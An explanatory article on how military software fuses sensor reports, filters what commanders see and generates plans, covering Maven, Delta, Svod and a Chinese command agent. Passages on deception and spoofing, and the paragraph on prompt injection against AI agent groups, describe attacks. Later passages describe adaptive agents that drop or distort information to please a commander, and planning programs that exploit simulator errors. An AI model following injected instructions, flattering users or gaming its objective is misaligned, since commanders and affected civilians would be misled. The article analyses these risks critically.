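In covariance intersection, the software gives one estimate a weight w between 0 and 1 and the other a weight of 1 − w, usually choosing the w that makes the final variance smallest. Because the two weights add up to one, the method cannot count shared information twice. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) illustrates this with two estimates that each have a variance of 1. The ordinary formula would reduce the variance to 0.5, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1 because the second estimate might be a copy of the first.

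This caution can waste useful information. In the circular example, covariance intersection gives the correct answer, 1,006 metres with an error of 18. But for the original drone and radar reports, which were independent, it would keep the drone's 1,000 metres and discard the radar. *State Estimation* (2026) calls such results pessimistic, since the method cannot use any independent information the reports contain. It does better when sensors have different strengths. Suppose a drone has an error of 20 metres east to west and 40 metres north to south, and a radar has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives an error of about 25 metres in both directions, compared with 18 if the reports were known to be independent.

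*Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes methods for wholly unknown dependence as mature and methods for partly known dependence as still being researched. Chong and his co-authors write that engineers have little guidance on choosing a method for a particular problem. Covariance intersection also takes each source's stated error as correct. If a radar's error is 80 metres but is reported as 40, the combined estimate may still be overconfident.

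### Old reports and wrong matches

A report that was correct when a soldier sent it can be wrong by the time a commander reads it. At an average of 30 km/h, the vehicle that the patrol saw at 05:40 could be 25 km away by 06:30. If the software records a delayed message's time of arrival instead of the time of observation, it treats the old position as current and can move the track back towards it.

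A stale track often shows up as a symbol that has not moved for a long time, or as a new report far outside the expected area. To limit the problem, the sensor can time-stamp its own reports, the filter can increase its estimate of the error until the next observation, and the system can drop tracks after a time limit that suits the object, such as a shorter one for a parked truck than for a bunker. When a report arrives late, the software can recalculate the track from the moment of observation.

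The acceptable delay depends on the decision. Watling argues that networks for directing fire must keep delays as short as possible, while a commander running the whole force can accept long delays but needs as complete a picture as the staff can reasonably assemble. A single map may work poorly for both if the people choosing targets cannot tell which tracks are current.

Wrong matches can happen even with fresh reports. Suppose a launcher and a tractor pass each other under trees and the software swaps their tracks. The software now gives the tractor a 97 percent probability of being a launcher. If there was a 30 percent chance of a swap, and the other vehicle was almost certainly a tractor, that probability should have dropped to about 68 percent after the crossing. Many systems that stored identity as a fixed label would not show this drop.

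An impossible jump in a track's speed or direction is one sign that a report was matched to the wrong track. Two tracks that always move together may be one vehicle counted twice, which inflates the estimate of enemy strength. The software can keep both possibilities open until another observation shows which is right, or compare features other than position, such as size, heat and radio signals. Joint probabilistic data association considers neighbouring tracks together, which helps stop them from merging.

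### Civilians who do not appear

Watling points out that without position reports from friendly soldiers' devices, troops have to confirm that a movement they detect is hostile before they fire. Civilians carry no such devices, so the picture includes them only if a sensor detects them and the software has a category for them, or if someone enters them by hand.

A building shown as empty on the map may have nobody inside, but it is also possible that a sensor missed the people there or that no sensor covered the building. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a building holds civilians, and a drone overhead would detect them only 30 percent of the time because of the roof. If the drone detects nobody, the chance that civilians are inside falls only to 41 percent. A second flight at the same angle may add almost no information, because the roof would block the view again.

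When sensors miss civilians, the error is hard to notice because the missing people trigger no alert. The best clue is a contradiction, such as the system showing no civilians in a town with thousands of residents. To reduce this risk, staff can record where and when each sensor looked and how likely it was to detect a person. They can also mark unsearched places as unknown and add information that sensors cannot provide, such as the locations of hospitals and shelters and reports from aid workers. This information can also go out of date. For example, displaced families may have moved since the last census.

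### Poor calibration

A system is well calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 90 of every 100 vehicles it labels "90 percent launcher" are launchers. Calibration can fail when conditions change. Suppose the vision model's false-alarm rate was 5 percent in open-desert tests but is 20 percent in woodland. If the software still uses the 5 percent rate in woodland, it will report a 67 percent chance of a launcher after one flag, when the true chance is 33 percent. After two independent flags, it will report 97 percent when the true chance is 69 percent.

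Reliable detection rates are hard to obtain. Ristic, an engineer who writes on tracking in the ISIF magazine, says the chance that a sensor detects an object at a given range depends on many unknown factors, including the environment and the object's size and reflectivity. He considers it almost impossible to model this chance precisely and reliably. One alternative to probability theory is possibility theory, which uses how possible each value is when its exact probability is unknown. In a study Ristic describes, filters based on the two theories followed an object equally well when their models were right. When the models were wrong, the filter based on possibility theory lost the object much less often. He cautions that possibility theory does not solve every problem and that the results are early.

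Finding poor calibration requires comparing the system's labels with what was really there. This is difficult in war because soldiers inspect only some of the vehicles, and those may not be typical. A vehicle that burned out in a strike may be impossible to identify. Testing in local terrain and weather helps, as does re-estimating the error rates after an enemy changes its camouflage or equipment.

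### Decoys and false signals

Combining more reports tends to cancel out random errors but not deception, because an enemy can make many sensors wrong in the same way. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles include 100 real launchers and 100 decoys that the vision model flags as often as real ones. If the model flags 90 launchers, 90 decoys and 40 of the other 800 vehicles, only 41 percent of its flags are correct. Requiring a second camera of the same type to flag the vehicle too raises this to about 49 percent. Adding more such cameras never raises it above 50 percent, because they all record the same convincing shape.

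A different kind of sensor helps more. If a thermal camera also flags 90 percent of launchers but only 10 percent of decoys, a vehicle that both cameras flag has an 88 percent chance of being a launcher. Disagreement between sensor types is therefore the best sign of a decoy, and software loses it by averaging their reports. Other signs are a lack of movement, wheel marks or radio signals. An enemy can make a decoy more convincing, for example by adding a heater or a transmitter, but this makes it more expensive.

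False position signals can corrupt the coordinates in sensor reports. Jamming drowns out the signal from navigation satellites, and the receiver usually detects that it has lost its position. Spoofing sends the receiver a false signal that looks genuine. If spoofing shifts a drone's calculated position 2 km east, the drone will report every vehicle 2 km too far east. Its reports will agree with each other, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

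Spoofing of a drone's satellite navigation can show up when the tracks it reports all shift together, when it reports a bridge where the map has none, or when its satellite positions disagree with its motion sensors. A slow attack is harder to detect. If the false signal moves the apparent position by 2 metres a second, no single step looks odd, but after ten minutes the error is 1.2 km. Authenticated signals make spoofing harder, and the drone can use landmarks in its camera image to find its position without satellites. Headquarters can also compare the drone's tracks with those from a ground radar at a surveyed position.

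Language models can also be deceived through prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material the model reads, such as a message or document, and the model follows it. Braga and colleagues cite tests in which attacks on groups of AI agents succeeded up to 100 percent of the time where safeguards were inadequate. They recommend that agents act only on commands from authenticated sources, and that designers prevent outside data from changing how agents behave. But authentication only establishes who sent a report, so an authenticated report from a friendly drone can still identify a wooden decoy as a real launcher.

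### Incompatible systems and classified data

Fusion also fails when reports never reach the same computer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, investigated this problem in CJADC2, the effort to connect US and allied forces. Its report, *Defense Command and Control* (2025), draws on interviews with officials from the military services and all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as space or transport.

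US operations centres were found to be still relying largely on "swivel chair" analysis, in which an analyst reads data from several systems on separate screens and retypes it into another system. This is partly because the systems use different formats and the data carries different security classifications. Retyping is slow, and the analyst may leave out the time of observation and the original source, the details fusion needs most. Without them, the next system cannot detect that a report is out of date or a copy of another.

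GAO traces the incompatible formats to the way the US military buys equipment. Each service wrote its own requirements and developed systems separately, and contractors used proprietary designs. Some also used proprietary application programming interfaces (the connections through which one program gets data from another), which limit the government's ability to link or update software. Officials also worried about depending on a single contractor's AI software, because switching later could be expensive. The Pentagon's digital and AI office said it was making progress with suppliers on interfaces. It told the auditors that the department would connect its separate data stores rather than create a single one.

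Even with a common format, classification rules would still limit who may see the data. Command and control data is often highly classified because it shows where forces are and can reveal how the US obtained the information. Some data also carries the label NOFORN, which bars anyone outside the US from seeing it. Officials told GAO that one secret NOFORN database was critical to cooperation between Australia, Britain and the US. Labels are difficult to remove, even if they were too strict. The services can classify data but lack the authority to arrange its transfer between classification levels, and officials blamed this for some of the longest delays in data sharing.

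Security classification can also cause double counting. An intelligence agency may remove the source from a report before passing it on. If an allied headquarters then receives the same sighting from two agencies, it may treat one report as confirmation of the other. The agencies could add an anonymous identifier that marks both reports as coming from the same observation without revealing the sensor.

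Even if the US has data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan, it cannot put them in the same data-sharing network unless they also have an agreement with each other, according to officials. US intelligence agencies follow different data standards and security rules from the military, and often do not provide their data to the wider Defense Department.

GAO's central criticism was that CJADC2 lacked direction. The Pentagon began the effort in 2019 and requested more than $1.4 billion for it in the 2025 budget. Its early slogan was to connect every sensor to every shooter, but a senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely saw this idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. An October 2024 document finally listed 12 functions that the systems should perform, including persistent tracking of targets. But the Pentagon still had no framework to guide spending or measure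 progress, and officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2. The team in charge considered problems such as overclassification beyond its authority.

The auditors did find progress in experiments. US Central Command said it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after it adopted data-sharing tools from one series of trials. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had processed 55 targets a day during one operation, and its officials believed that advanced AI could raise this to 5,000. The tenfold increase is the command's own claim, and the 5,000 is a forecast. All these figures measure speed rather than how many targets were correctly identified, and the tracks behind them could contain any of the errors above.

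GAO recommended that the Pentagon create a framework for CJADC2 investment, share the lessons of its experiments, and identify and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with the last two and partly with the first, because it expected an existing management process to do much of this. In July 2026 GAO still listed all three as open. GAO later reviewed Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's own programme for a new battlefield network. According to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army's battlefield network modernization plans*, GAO again found gaps in the available information, including on the schedule.

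## What the system shows a commander and what it leaves out

If the Pentagon connects its systems, each headquarters will receive more tracks, but its commander will have no extra time to read them. Suppose a brigade's system holds 2,000 tracks, and 20 of them matter to a decision the commander has to make before noon. The software has to narrow the 2,000 to something close to those 20.

### Filters and alert thresholds

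A filter removes every track that fails a fixed test. The brigade might hide anything more than 30 km away, anything no sensor has detected for an hour and anything labelled civilian. These rules are sensible, but they also remove from the map a launcher that has sat undetected under trees for 70 minutes and a column of families on the road the brigade plans to use.

Staffs filtered reports long before they had decision-support software. US commanders name their critical information requirements, the facts they most need for their next decisions, and their staffs watch for anything relevant to them. *從美軍對戰場「指揮官關鍵情資需求」談知識管理* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese naval officer's article on the US practice, recommends adjusting these requirements as the situation changes, because a commander's mental capacity is limited however fast the network is.

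*Algorithm and simulation of automatic recommendation based on information requirements* (2024), a paper in the Chinese journal *Command Control and Simulation*, describes software that compares the text of each report with the text of the commander's requirements and recommends the closest matches. A commander who asks "Will the enemy cross the river tonight?" would want to know that a patrol has found fresh tyre marks on the bank, but the question and the report share almost no words. Software that compares meanings instead of words might match them, but only if the commander had thought to ask about the river.

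An alert threshold works differently. The software gives every track a score, say from 0 to 100, and shows only those above a chosen number. The brigade's 2,000 tracks might produce these results:

| Score needed for an alert | Important tracks shown | Important tracks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 19 | 1 | 198 |
| 60 | 16 | 4 | 40 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Recall, the share of important tracks that the system shows, falls from 95 to 80 to 50 percent as the threshold rises. Precision, the share of alerts that concern important tracks, rises from 9 to 29 to 67 percent. A supplier could reach 100 percent recall by setting the system to send an alert for all 2,000 tracks, so a recall figure means little without the precision figure.

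The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one miss does as much harm as five false alarms, a threshold of 80 does the least total harm (10 misses × 5 + 5 false alarms = 55, against 60 at a threshold of 60 and 203 at a threshold of 40). If a miss is ten times as bad, the best threshold is 60, and if it is a hundred times as bad, the best is 40. A brigade that expects a missile attack should therefore accept more false alarms than one resting far behind the front. This makes the threshold a tactical choice, even if the brigade still uses the default an engineer set.

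The calculation assumes that the officer reads every alert. At the middle threshold, an officer who needs a minute per alert can read all 56 within an hour and will see 16 important tracks. At the lowest threshold there are 217 alerts, and the officer can read only 60 of them in that hour. If the alerts arrive in no useful order, those 60 will include about five important tracks, fewer than the officer would see at the middle threshold.

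### Priority scores, summaries and queries

Sorting the alerts by score would fix that, since the 56 highest would come first. The order would then depend on how the score is calculated. A simple version multiplies the probability that a label is right by a rating of how dangerous the object would be. A distant vehicle with a 67 percent chance of being a rocket launcher, rated 10 for danger, scores 6.7. A vehicle near the bridge with a 97 percent chance of being a scout car, rated 5, scores 4.9 and comes second. If the designers double the score of anything that could reach the brigade within an hour, the scout car scores 9.7 and comes first. The column of families scores zero in both versions, however likely it is that they are there, because the score measures only danger to the brigade.

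A language model that summarizes forty overnight reports in five sentences has to leave out nearly everything, and it follows no fixed rule that an officer could look up. It can also change a report's meaning by dropping a single word, such as "possibly".

When an officer types a question in plain language, the software turns it into a search of the tracks and reports, and a language model writes an answer from the results. Suppose the officer asks whether there are tanks near the bridge, and the software searches for tracks labelled "tank" within 2 km. The search would miss a column of tanks 3 km away, or a closer one labelled "unknown vehicles", and the officer would read that there are none. Showing the search terms next to the answer would give the officer a chance to notice what the search had left out.

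### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, the platform that staffs work with, combines many of these functions on one map. "Maven" still refers to the whole Pentagon programme, including the vision models that other teams build. Google was an early partner in Project Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir stepped in soon afterwards. CSIS assembled its account of the platform from Pentagon demonstrations, interviews, Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and unpublished Palantir documents, so some of the detail is Palantir's own description.

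The map can draw on drone video, satellite radar, ground radar, intercepted signals and written documents. According to Manson, US Central Command had 179 feeds in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The number of feeds doesn't measure how much ground they cover, because many of them could show the same road.

Computer-vision models search the imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts then confirm or reject the label. CSIS calls this review quick and straightforward and writes that the platform speeds up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement, but it cites no measurement of either. As with any alert, analysts can reject a wrong box but have nothing to review when the models miss a launcher.

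*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) describes algorithms called Broad Area Surveillance-Targeting, which fuse data from several sensors and present enemy systems in order of priority. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user works in one interface to pick a detected target, compare nearby aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result.

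Most public information about the language-model tools comes from Palantir. Its unpublished documents describe Maven Threads, which lets users analyse documents they upload; Maven Agent Studio, which provides assistants that can access an organisation's own information; and Maven Logic, which lets staff build language-model functions without writing code. They also describe a tool that helps staff decide which intelligence they may release to allies. A 2023 Palantir demonstration showed an analyst asking an assistant about the battlefield and receiving proposed plans, but the scenario was fictional and the features were not yet available. In March 2026 the company published examples in which an agent answered questions about objects that another firm's AI had detected. These vendor demonstrations give no error rates.

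One account from outside the company comes from Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. He told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. Finding patterns in old detections could help an analyst who has only looked at today's. But any statement about an enemy's intentions is an estimate, and analysts will find it harder to tell the estimate from the facts if a model writes "twelve vehicles moved north" and "the enemy is preparing to attack" in the same paragraph.

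These tools have so far run on Anthropic's model Claude, but other models may replace it because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. A change of model could alter what commanders read, since two models can summarise the same reports differently. A headquarters would need to test its summaries again after a switch.

The number of users is also partly an estimate. The platform reportedly had more than 20,000 in May 2025. CSIS reached a figure of roughly 80,000 by applying Palantir's claim that the number has doubled every six months for more than two years. Neither figure separates people who use the platform all day from people who only have an account. The platform's reach is better established. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), the US military uses it in every combatant command. NATO allies use it too.

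On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in a memo that the Maven Smart System would become a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. He expected the change to stabilise its funding, and he ordered that oversight move to the Pentagon's digital and AI office within 30 days. The 2027 budget request includes a combined $2.3 billion for Maven and a second system, the Joint Fires Network. The designation makes Maven harder to cancel and easier for commands to plan around, but it doesn't show how accurate the system is.

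### Odin, Delta and Svod

Maven was developed to find targets, and its display still reflects that. The US Army's Project Odin starts from the commander's plan. It monitors a unit's supplies, locations, sensor coverage, weather and terrain so that staff can see when events depart from the plan. For example, if a fuel convoy is two hours late, an attack that depends on it may have to be delayed, and staff need to know before the attack is due to start. Major Aaron Phillips, who used Odin at a training centre, told the US Army that it let staffs concentrate on choosing their next action instead of tracking current and past actions.

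That would help short-handed staffs. It also means that whoever enters the plan decides what Odin monitors, so it gives no warning when an unwritten assumption, such as that a bridge will hold a tank, proves false. The evidence is also thin, since the Army's article reports praise from one user and no test results. The article calls Odin "a fielded system", but the project's technical lead said that its parts were at different stages and that some were ready for soldiers to use at experiments. The tool that generates new plans was still in research in July 2025.

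Ukraine's Delta has had much more use in war. Matei and Reed write that it began as a digital map and became a cloud-based system for the whole Ukrainian military. An application called Avengers detects enemy equipment in thousands of video streams at once, and a platform called Vezha processes drone footage for analysts to identify and classify what it shows. At a NATO exercise in July 2024, Delta exchanged data with 15 command systems from 10 countries. The exercise tested whether the systems were compatible and didn't measure how often Avengers mistakes a tractor for a gun. Years of use in a large war are better evidence that soldiers find Delta useful, but they can't show what information it leaves out.

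Russia's Svod is the least documented of these systems. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, an article from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, describes the reported roll-out of this software, which combines data from drones, sensors and battlefield reports for commanders and forward units. The analyst Kateryna Bondar, cited in the article, considers Svod less centralised than the networks the US and other Western countries have tried to build. Svod is meant to speed up decisions at lower levels of command. Military analysts quoted in the article say one reason for this was Russian officers' slowness in individual engagements.

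Giving the picture to lower levels changes who does the filtering. A company commander who sees the drone reports directly does not have to wait for a division to forward them. But a company has few people to check a label, and the officer most likely to act on it within seconds also has the least time to question it. No public test shows whether Svod has made Russian units faster.

### The Chinese experiment

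Maven, Odin and Delta mostly display what sensors have found. In 2026 researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology reported an AI agent that looks for what is missing. The agent combines a language model with live battlefield data and picks out critical information requirements, here meaning the unknowns on which a mission depends. Bo Huang led the team, and its paper appeared in *Command Control and Simulation* on 12 March, according to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026).

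The researchers compared the agent with five military experts in a simulated landing. The experts had an average of 12 years' service and had studied amphibious warfare. La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026) reports that, as troops pushed inland, the agent detected an enemy armoured battalion on the move, compared the situation with military doctrine and found that nothing was known about the enemy's reserves, which could have been waiting in ambush. This took seconds, whereas people would have had to discuss the problem.

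Doctrine describes the units an enemy force should have, so the software can list those that no sensor has found. This could correct the main weakness of an alert. The method works less well against an enemy who has no reserve or who hides it somewhere doctrine would not suggest. La República writes that the agent then assigned reconnaissance units to the search, but Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani* says it recommended assigning them, which would leave the decision with a person.

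The coverage doesn't make clear what its two headline figures mean, a decision cycle 43 percent faster and recall above 90 percent. Digi24 gives the 43 percent both as an advantage over experienced commanders and as an improvement on the command team's own earlier speed. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because a 20-minute cycle would fall to about 11 minutes if its length were cut by 43 percent, but only to about 14 if the rate of work rose by 43 percent.

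The recall figure could refer to two different abilities. CW Pakistan describes an agent that recalled vital data with over 90 percent accuracy while jamming disrupted communications, which would make it a test of memory. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* uses the same number for accuracy in identifying relevant information, which is closer to the recall of an alert system. In that case, the precision is missing, meaning the share of flagged items that are actually critical. An agent that flags 18 of 20 critical unknowns along with 200 trivial ones has 90 percent recall but would overwhelm its commander with trivial alerts.

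The researchers acknowledge that the agent depends heavily on historical data and may struggle in a situation without precedent. They tested it only in conventional amphibious scenarios and say it would need adapting for cities and mountains. They also describe a "cold start" problem, in which the agent has no baseline for a commander who is new or has no recorded decisions. CW Pakistan writes that Chinese military leaders value such tools because most of their personnel have never fought. If so, the agent would work least well for some of the officers who most need it.

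The test also used only five experts, so one slow officer could noticeably shift the average. The team that built the agent also ran the comparison. The paper reportedly says the agent is already part of a battalion command platform, but the results come from a simulation and don't show how it performs in the field.

The coverage also relies on one newspaper, the South China Morning Post, which is the source for both Digi24 and The Defense Post. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* disputed an earlier story that the newspaper had drawn from the same journal. That story linked Baidu to a military laboratory, and the company's shares fell 11.5 percent on the next trading day. The journal belongs to a research institute of a state-owned shipbuilder with a large defence business. These concerns don't show that the experiment is false, but its numbers need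 checking against the paper itself before anyone uses them.

Chinese interest in such tools is easier to establish. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of the Chinese military's public requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 to learn what it wants from AI in command, intelligence and targeting. The requests show what the military wants to buy, which may differ from what it receives.

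### How a display can steer a decision

What a display shows can determine much of a decision before anyone proposes a plan. In the bridge example, suppose the battalion has three pieces of information. The vehicle with the tall antenna scores 82. Engine noise that a sensor picked up near the ford upstream scores 55. A farmer has phoned to say strangers asked him how deep the ford is, but nobody has entered this into the system. If the alert threshold is 60, the commander sees only the alert about the bridge.

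The planners then draw up options for the bridge, and however carefully they compare them, none covers the ford. The commander approves a plan freely but has had no real chance to choose the right one. An officer who checks the plan against the display will find that they agree, because the planners worked from the display.

The order of a list can have a similar effect even when the system hides nothing. If the engine noise is fortieth on the list, below a page of routine vehicle sightings, a commander with five minutes won't reach it, though anyone who later examines the records will find that the system reported it.

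A confident summary is hard to guard against because it can be accurate and still leave out how limited the evidence is. A system could report the same evidence as "Enemy scouts at the bridge, crossing likely tonight" or as "one patrol saw one vehicle through mist at 05:40, and we have no camera at the ford". A commander might act on the first report, but would have reason to send someone to look at the ford after reading the second.

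Project Ploughshares calls the long-term result "cognitive compression", in which people formally remain in charge but work within limits that machines increasingly set. It quotes researchers at the University of Southern Denmark, who find that people struggle to choose alternatives once a system has presented one or a few options. The article argues that this can happen but does not measure how often.

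Systems that adapt to their user may also omit or distort information to suit that user. The Cove describes an imagined agent that trains beside one commander for years and learns how that person thinks and takes in information. Such an agent could present the picture in the form the commander grasps fastest, but it could also learn that the commander never opens supply reports and stop showing them. The Chinese agent needs a record of past decisions, which suggests that it adapts in a similar way. In June 2026, PLA Daily, the Chinese military's own newspaper, warned that AI models that alter facts to suit a user's biases pose a "severe threat", according to Liu (2026), *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*.

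### The reply that human staffs filter too

Defenders of these systems can answer that commanders have never had complete information. Matei and Reed describe the US Army's planning process as a form of organised information asymmetry, in which staff filter what goes up to the commander and send down only essential instructions. They cite research by Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis, who found that decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse. On this view, the staff's job already includes deciding what to leave out, and software can do it better.

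It would be unfair to compare the software with a perfect staff. Before Maven, drones in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes recorded around the clock without anyone watching the footage, which left out more information than any software threshold would. Human staffs are also slow, and CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that AI can cut decision times from days to minutes. Some staff officers, concerned about their careers, tell generals what they want to hear.

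But people and software tend to leave things out in different ways. A commander can ask an intelligence officer what she dropped and why, and she can answer in terms of the mission. She may also break her own rule when the farmer's call seems odd. Software with a threshold of 60 leaves out anything that scores 59, every time.

Headquarters that use the same software can also make the same mistakes. If three officers each miss 20 percent of important tracks, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same track less than 1 percent of the time. If the software misses 20 percent, three headquarters that run it on the same data with the same settings will all miss the same tracks. The real difference is smaller because officers who went to the same schools make some of the same mistakes, but a second headquarters adds little protection if it looks at an identical list.

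Matei and Reed open their article with a Ukrainian captain looking at an uncluttered display with a single important alert about an armoured column that has halted in a ravine. The software suggests an artillery staging point, and he requests a strike without looking at the full feeds. They present this as command "unburdened by data overload", and a clear screen is very useful under fire. But the captain's judgement is only as good as the choice of what to put on the screen. If a report of families sheltering in the ravine had fallen below the alert threshold, it would not have appeared on his display.

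Unlike a human staff, software can keep a record of everything it hid, and engineers can rerun old reports with a different threshold. Searching that record by hand is slow, though. At the brigade's middle setting, the system hides 1,944 tracks, four of them important. An officer who checks 100 hidden tracks at random has a 19 percent chance of finding at least one of the four, and would have to check about 850 for a 90 percent chance. Starting with the tracks that scored just under 60 should be quicker if the score is a reasonable guide to importance.

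## How software generates and ranks plans

Even if the ford upstream does appear on the battalion's map, somebody still has to decide which unit does what, where and when.

### What a planning tool needs to know

Human planners pick up much of what they need from training and conversation. Software needs it in a form it can calculate with. For the battalion at the river, the inputs might look like this:

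| Input | Example | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep the enemy off the south bank until Thursday | The score counts ground held and ignores casualties |
| Resources | Three companies, two drones, fuel for 200 km | A company appears at full strength after losing 30 soldiers |
| Limits | The reserve stays within an hour of the bridge | Everyone knows the limit and nobody types it in |
| Map | Roads, fords, slopes, enemy positions | A damaged bridge still counts as able to carry a tank |
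| Rules | No artillery within 500 metres of the hospital | The hospital has moved into a school |

The aim is the hardest input to enter. Software ranks plans by a numerical score, so someone has to turn "hold the river with few losses" into a formula. Any formula that includes both time and casualties implies how many hours of delay are worth one casualty, a rate few commanders would want to state aloud.

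Most planning tools need a forecast of what the enemy will do. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) warn that a wrong forecast can ruin a plan based on it. They present a design, without test results, for software that would cover planning from mission analysis to the choice of a plan. They also note that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature any country's planning software is.

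### Optimisation

Optimisation software finds the best plan according to a formula. Suppose the battalion has to send one patrol to each of three places, and the travel times in minutes are:

| Patrol | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 7 |

A hurried officer might assign the shortest trip first, which sends patrol A to place 1 in 2 minutes. The shortest remaining trip is C's to place 2, at 6 minutes, which leaves B an 8-minute trip to place 3, for a total of 16 minutes. The best plan sends A to place 2, B to place 1 and C to place 3, for a total of 13 minutes. A's and C's trips are each a minute longer than in the first plan, but B's is five minutes shorter.

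With three patrols there are only six possible plans, and anyone can check them all. Ten patrols and ten places allow 3.6 million plans, and twenty of each allow about 2.4 billion billion. The Hungarian method, the classic technique for assignment problems, finds the best plan without checking every one. It relies on the fact that every plan uses exactly one number from each row and each column. Subtracting the same amount from a whole row or column therefore shortens every plan equally and does not change which plan is best. Taking 2 from A's row, 3 from B's, 6 from C's and then 1 from the column for place 3 removes 12 minutes and leaves:

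| Patrol | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A 12-minute plan would have to send each patrol to a different place where it has a zero. Patrols A and B have zeros only at place 1, so no such plan exists. Because the times are whole minutes, no plan can take less than 13 minutes.

Optimisation's great strength is this kind of proof, which a computer can produce for hundreds of patrols in moments. It suits problems with clear numbers, such as matching trucks to loads or aircraft to tankers.

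But the proof covers only the numbers in the table. Perhaps B can reach place 1 in 3 minutes only by crossing an open field in view of the enemy, while every other route has cover. If nobody scored risk, the software will send B across the field and correctly report that the plan is optimal in minutes. Counting exposed crossings as well gives a different view of the six plans:

| Plan | Total minutes | Exposed crossings |
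|---|---|---|
| A to 2, B to 1, C to 3 | 13 | 1 |
| A to 1, B to 3, C to 2 | 16 | 0 |
| A to 1, B to 2, C to 3 | 18 | 0 |
| A to 2, B to 3, C to 1 | 18 | 0 |
| A to 3, B to 1, C to 2 | 18 | 1 |
| A to 3, B to 2, C to 1 | 25 | 0 |

The planners can discard the last four, because the 16-minute plan is faster than all of them and no more exposed. Choosing between the other two takes judgement. If the planners add a penalty of more than 3 minutes for crossing the field, the 16-minute plan ranks first. With a penalty of 2 minutes, the plan in which B crosses the field still ranks first. The commander can see this choice and make it herself only if the display lists both plans, rather than just the top one.

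Total time may also be the wrong thing to minimise. If an attack cannot start until all three patrols are in place, the attack time depends on the last arrival. The last patrol arrives after 7 minutes in the 13-minute plan and after 8 minutes in the 16-minute plan, so avoiding the field delays the attack by just one minute.

The software also treats estimates as exact. If mud adds 4 minutes to C's trip to place 3, the top-ranked plan takes 17 minutes and is no longer the fastest.

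### Search with simulation

A simulation includes an enemy, which the patrol table does not, so software can use it to automate the wargaming that staffs do by hand. The program takes a candidate plan, works out the enemy's likely response, then the friendly reply, and so on to the end of the battle. It scores the result, changes the plan and tries again. If each side has five options in each of six turns, there are about 244 million ways the battle could go, so the program explores only the promising ones.

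Simulation can reveal problems that a table of travel times cannot, such as a ford left unguarded after the reserve moves. US Army observers have seen division staffs skip wargaming altogether, and even a rough simulation might be an improvement for them.

Because luck affects battles, the program has to run each plan many times. A plan that succeeds in 65 of 100 runs may be no better than one that succeeds in 60, since the difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Luck matters even more when the program picks the best of many plans. If 1,000 plans each have a true success rate of 50 percent and the program runs each of them 100 times, the top plan will appear to succeed about 66 percent of the time. Running the leading plans again with new random numbers reveals this error.

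Running a simulation more times cannot correct a false assumption in it. If the simulated enemy crosses rivers only at bridges, plans that ignore fords will score very well. Some of the simulations that Park and colleagues review include leadership, morale and training, but someone has to estimate those values for an enemy who keeps them secret.

A program that learns by playing against a simulator can exploit the simulator's mistakes. If simulated tanks never run out of fuel, the winning plan might send them on a 600 km detour. Commanders may struggle to understand why such a program prefers one plan to another. Park and colleagues see this as a serious weakness in systems that learn directly from raw data, and consider software that follows written rules easier to explain.

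### Language models that draft plans

Optimisation and simulation both need someone to turn the situation into numbers and rules, whereas a language model can start from documents. COA-GPT, an experimental system from 2024, puts military doctrine into the model's instructions. According to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), a commander can then enter a mission as text or images and receive courses of action within seconds.

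The US military is also developing Thunderforge, a prototype from Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, says it is intended to draft operation plans and orders and wargame them automatically, starting with the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. These aims are not evidence of how well it performs.

*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the usual objection that language models reason badly, and cites earlier advice to use them only as aids to human operators. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) provides more precise evidence. It tested twenty models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents,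 some of them incomplete or contradictory. They also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items for grading the models' briefs of up to 3,000 words.

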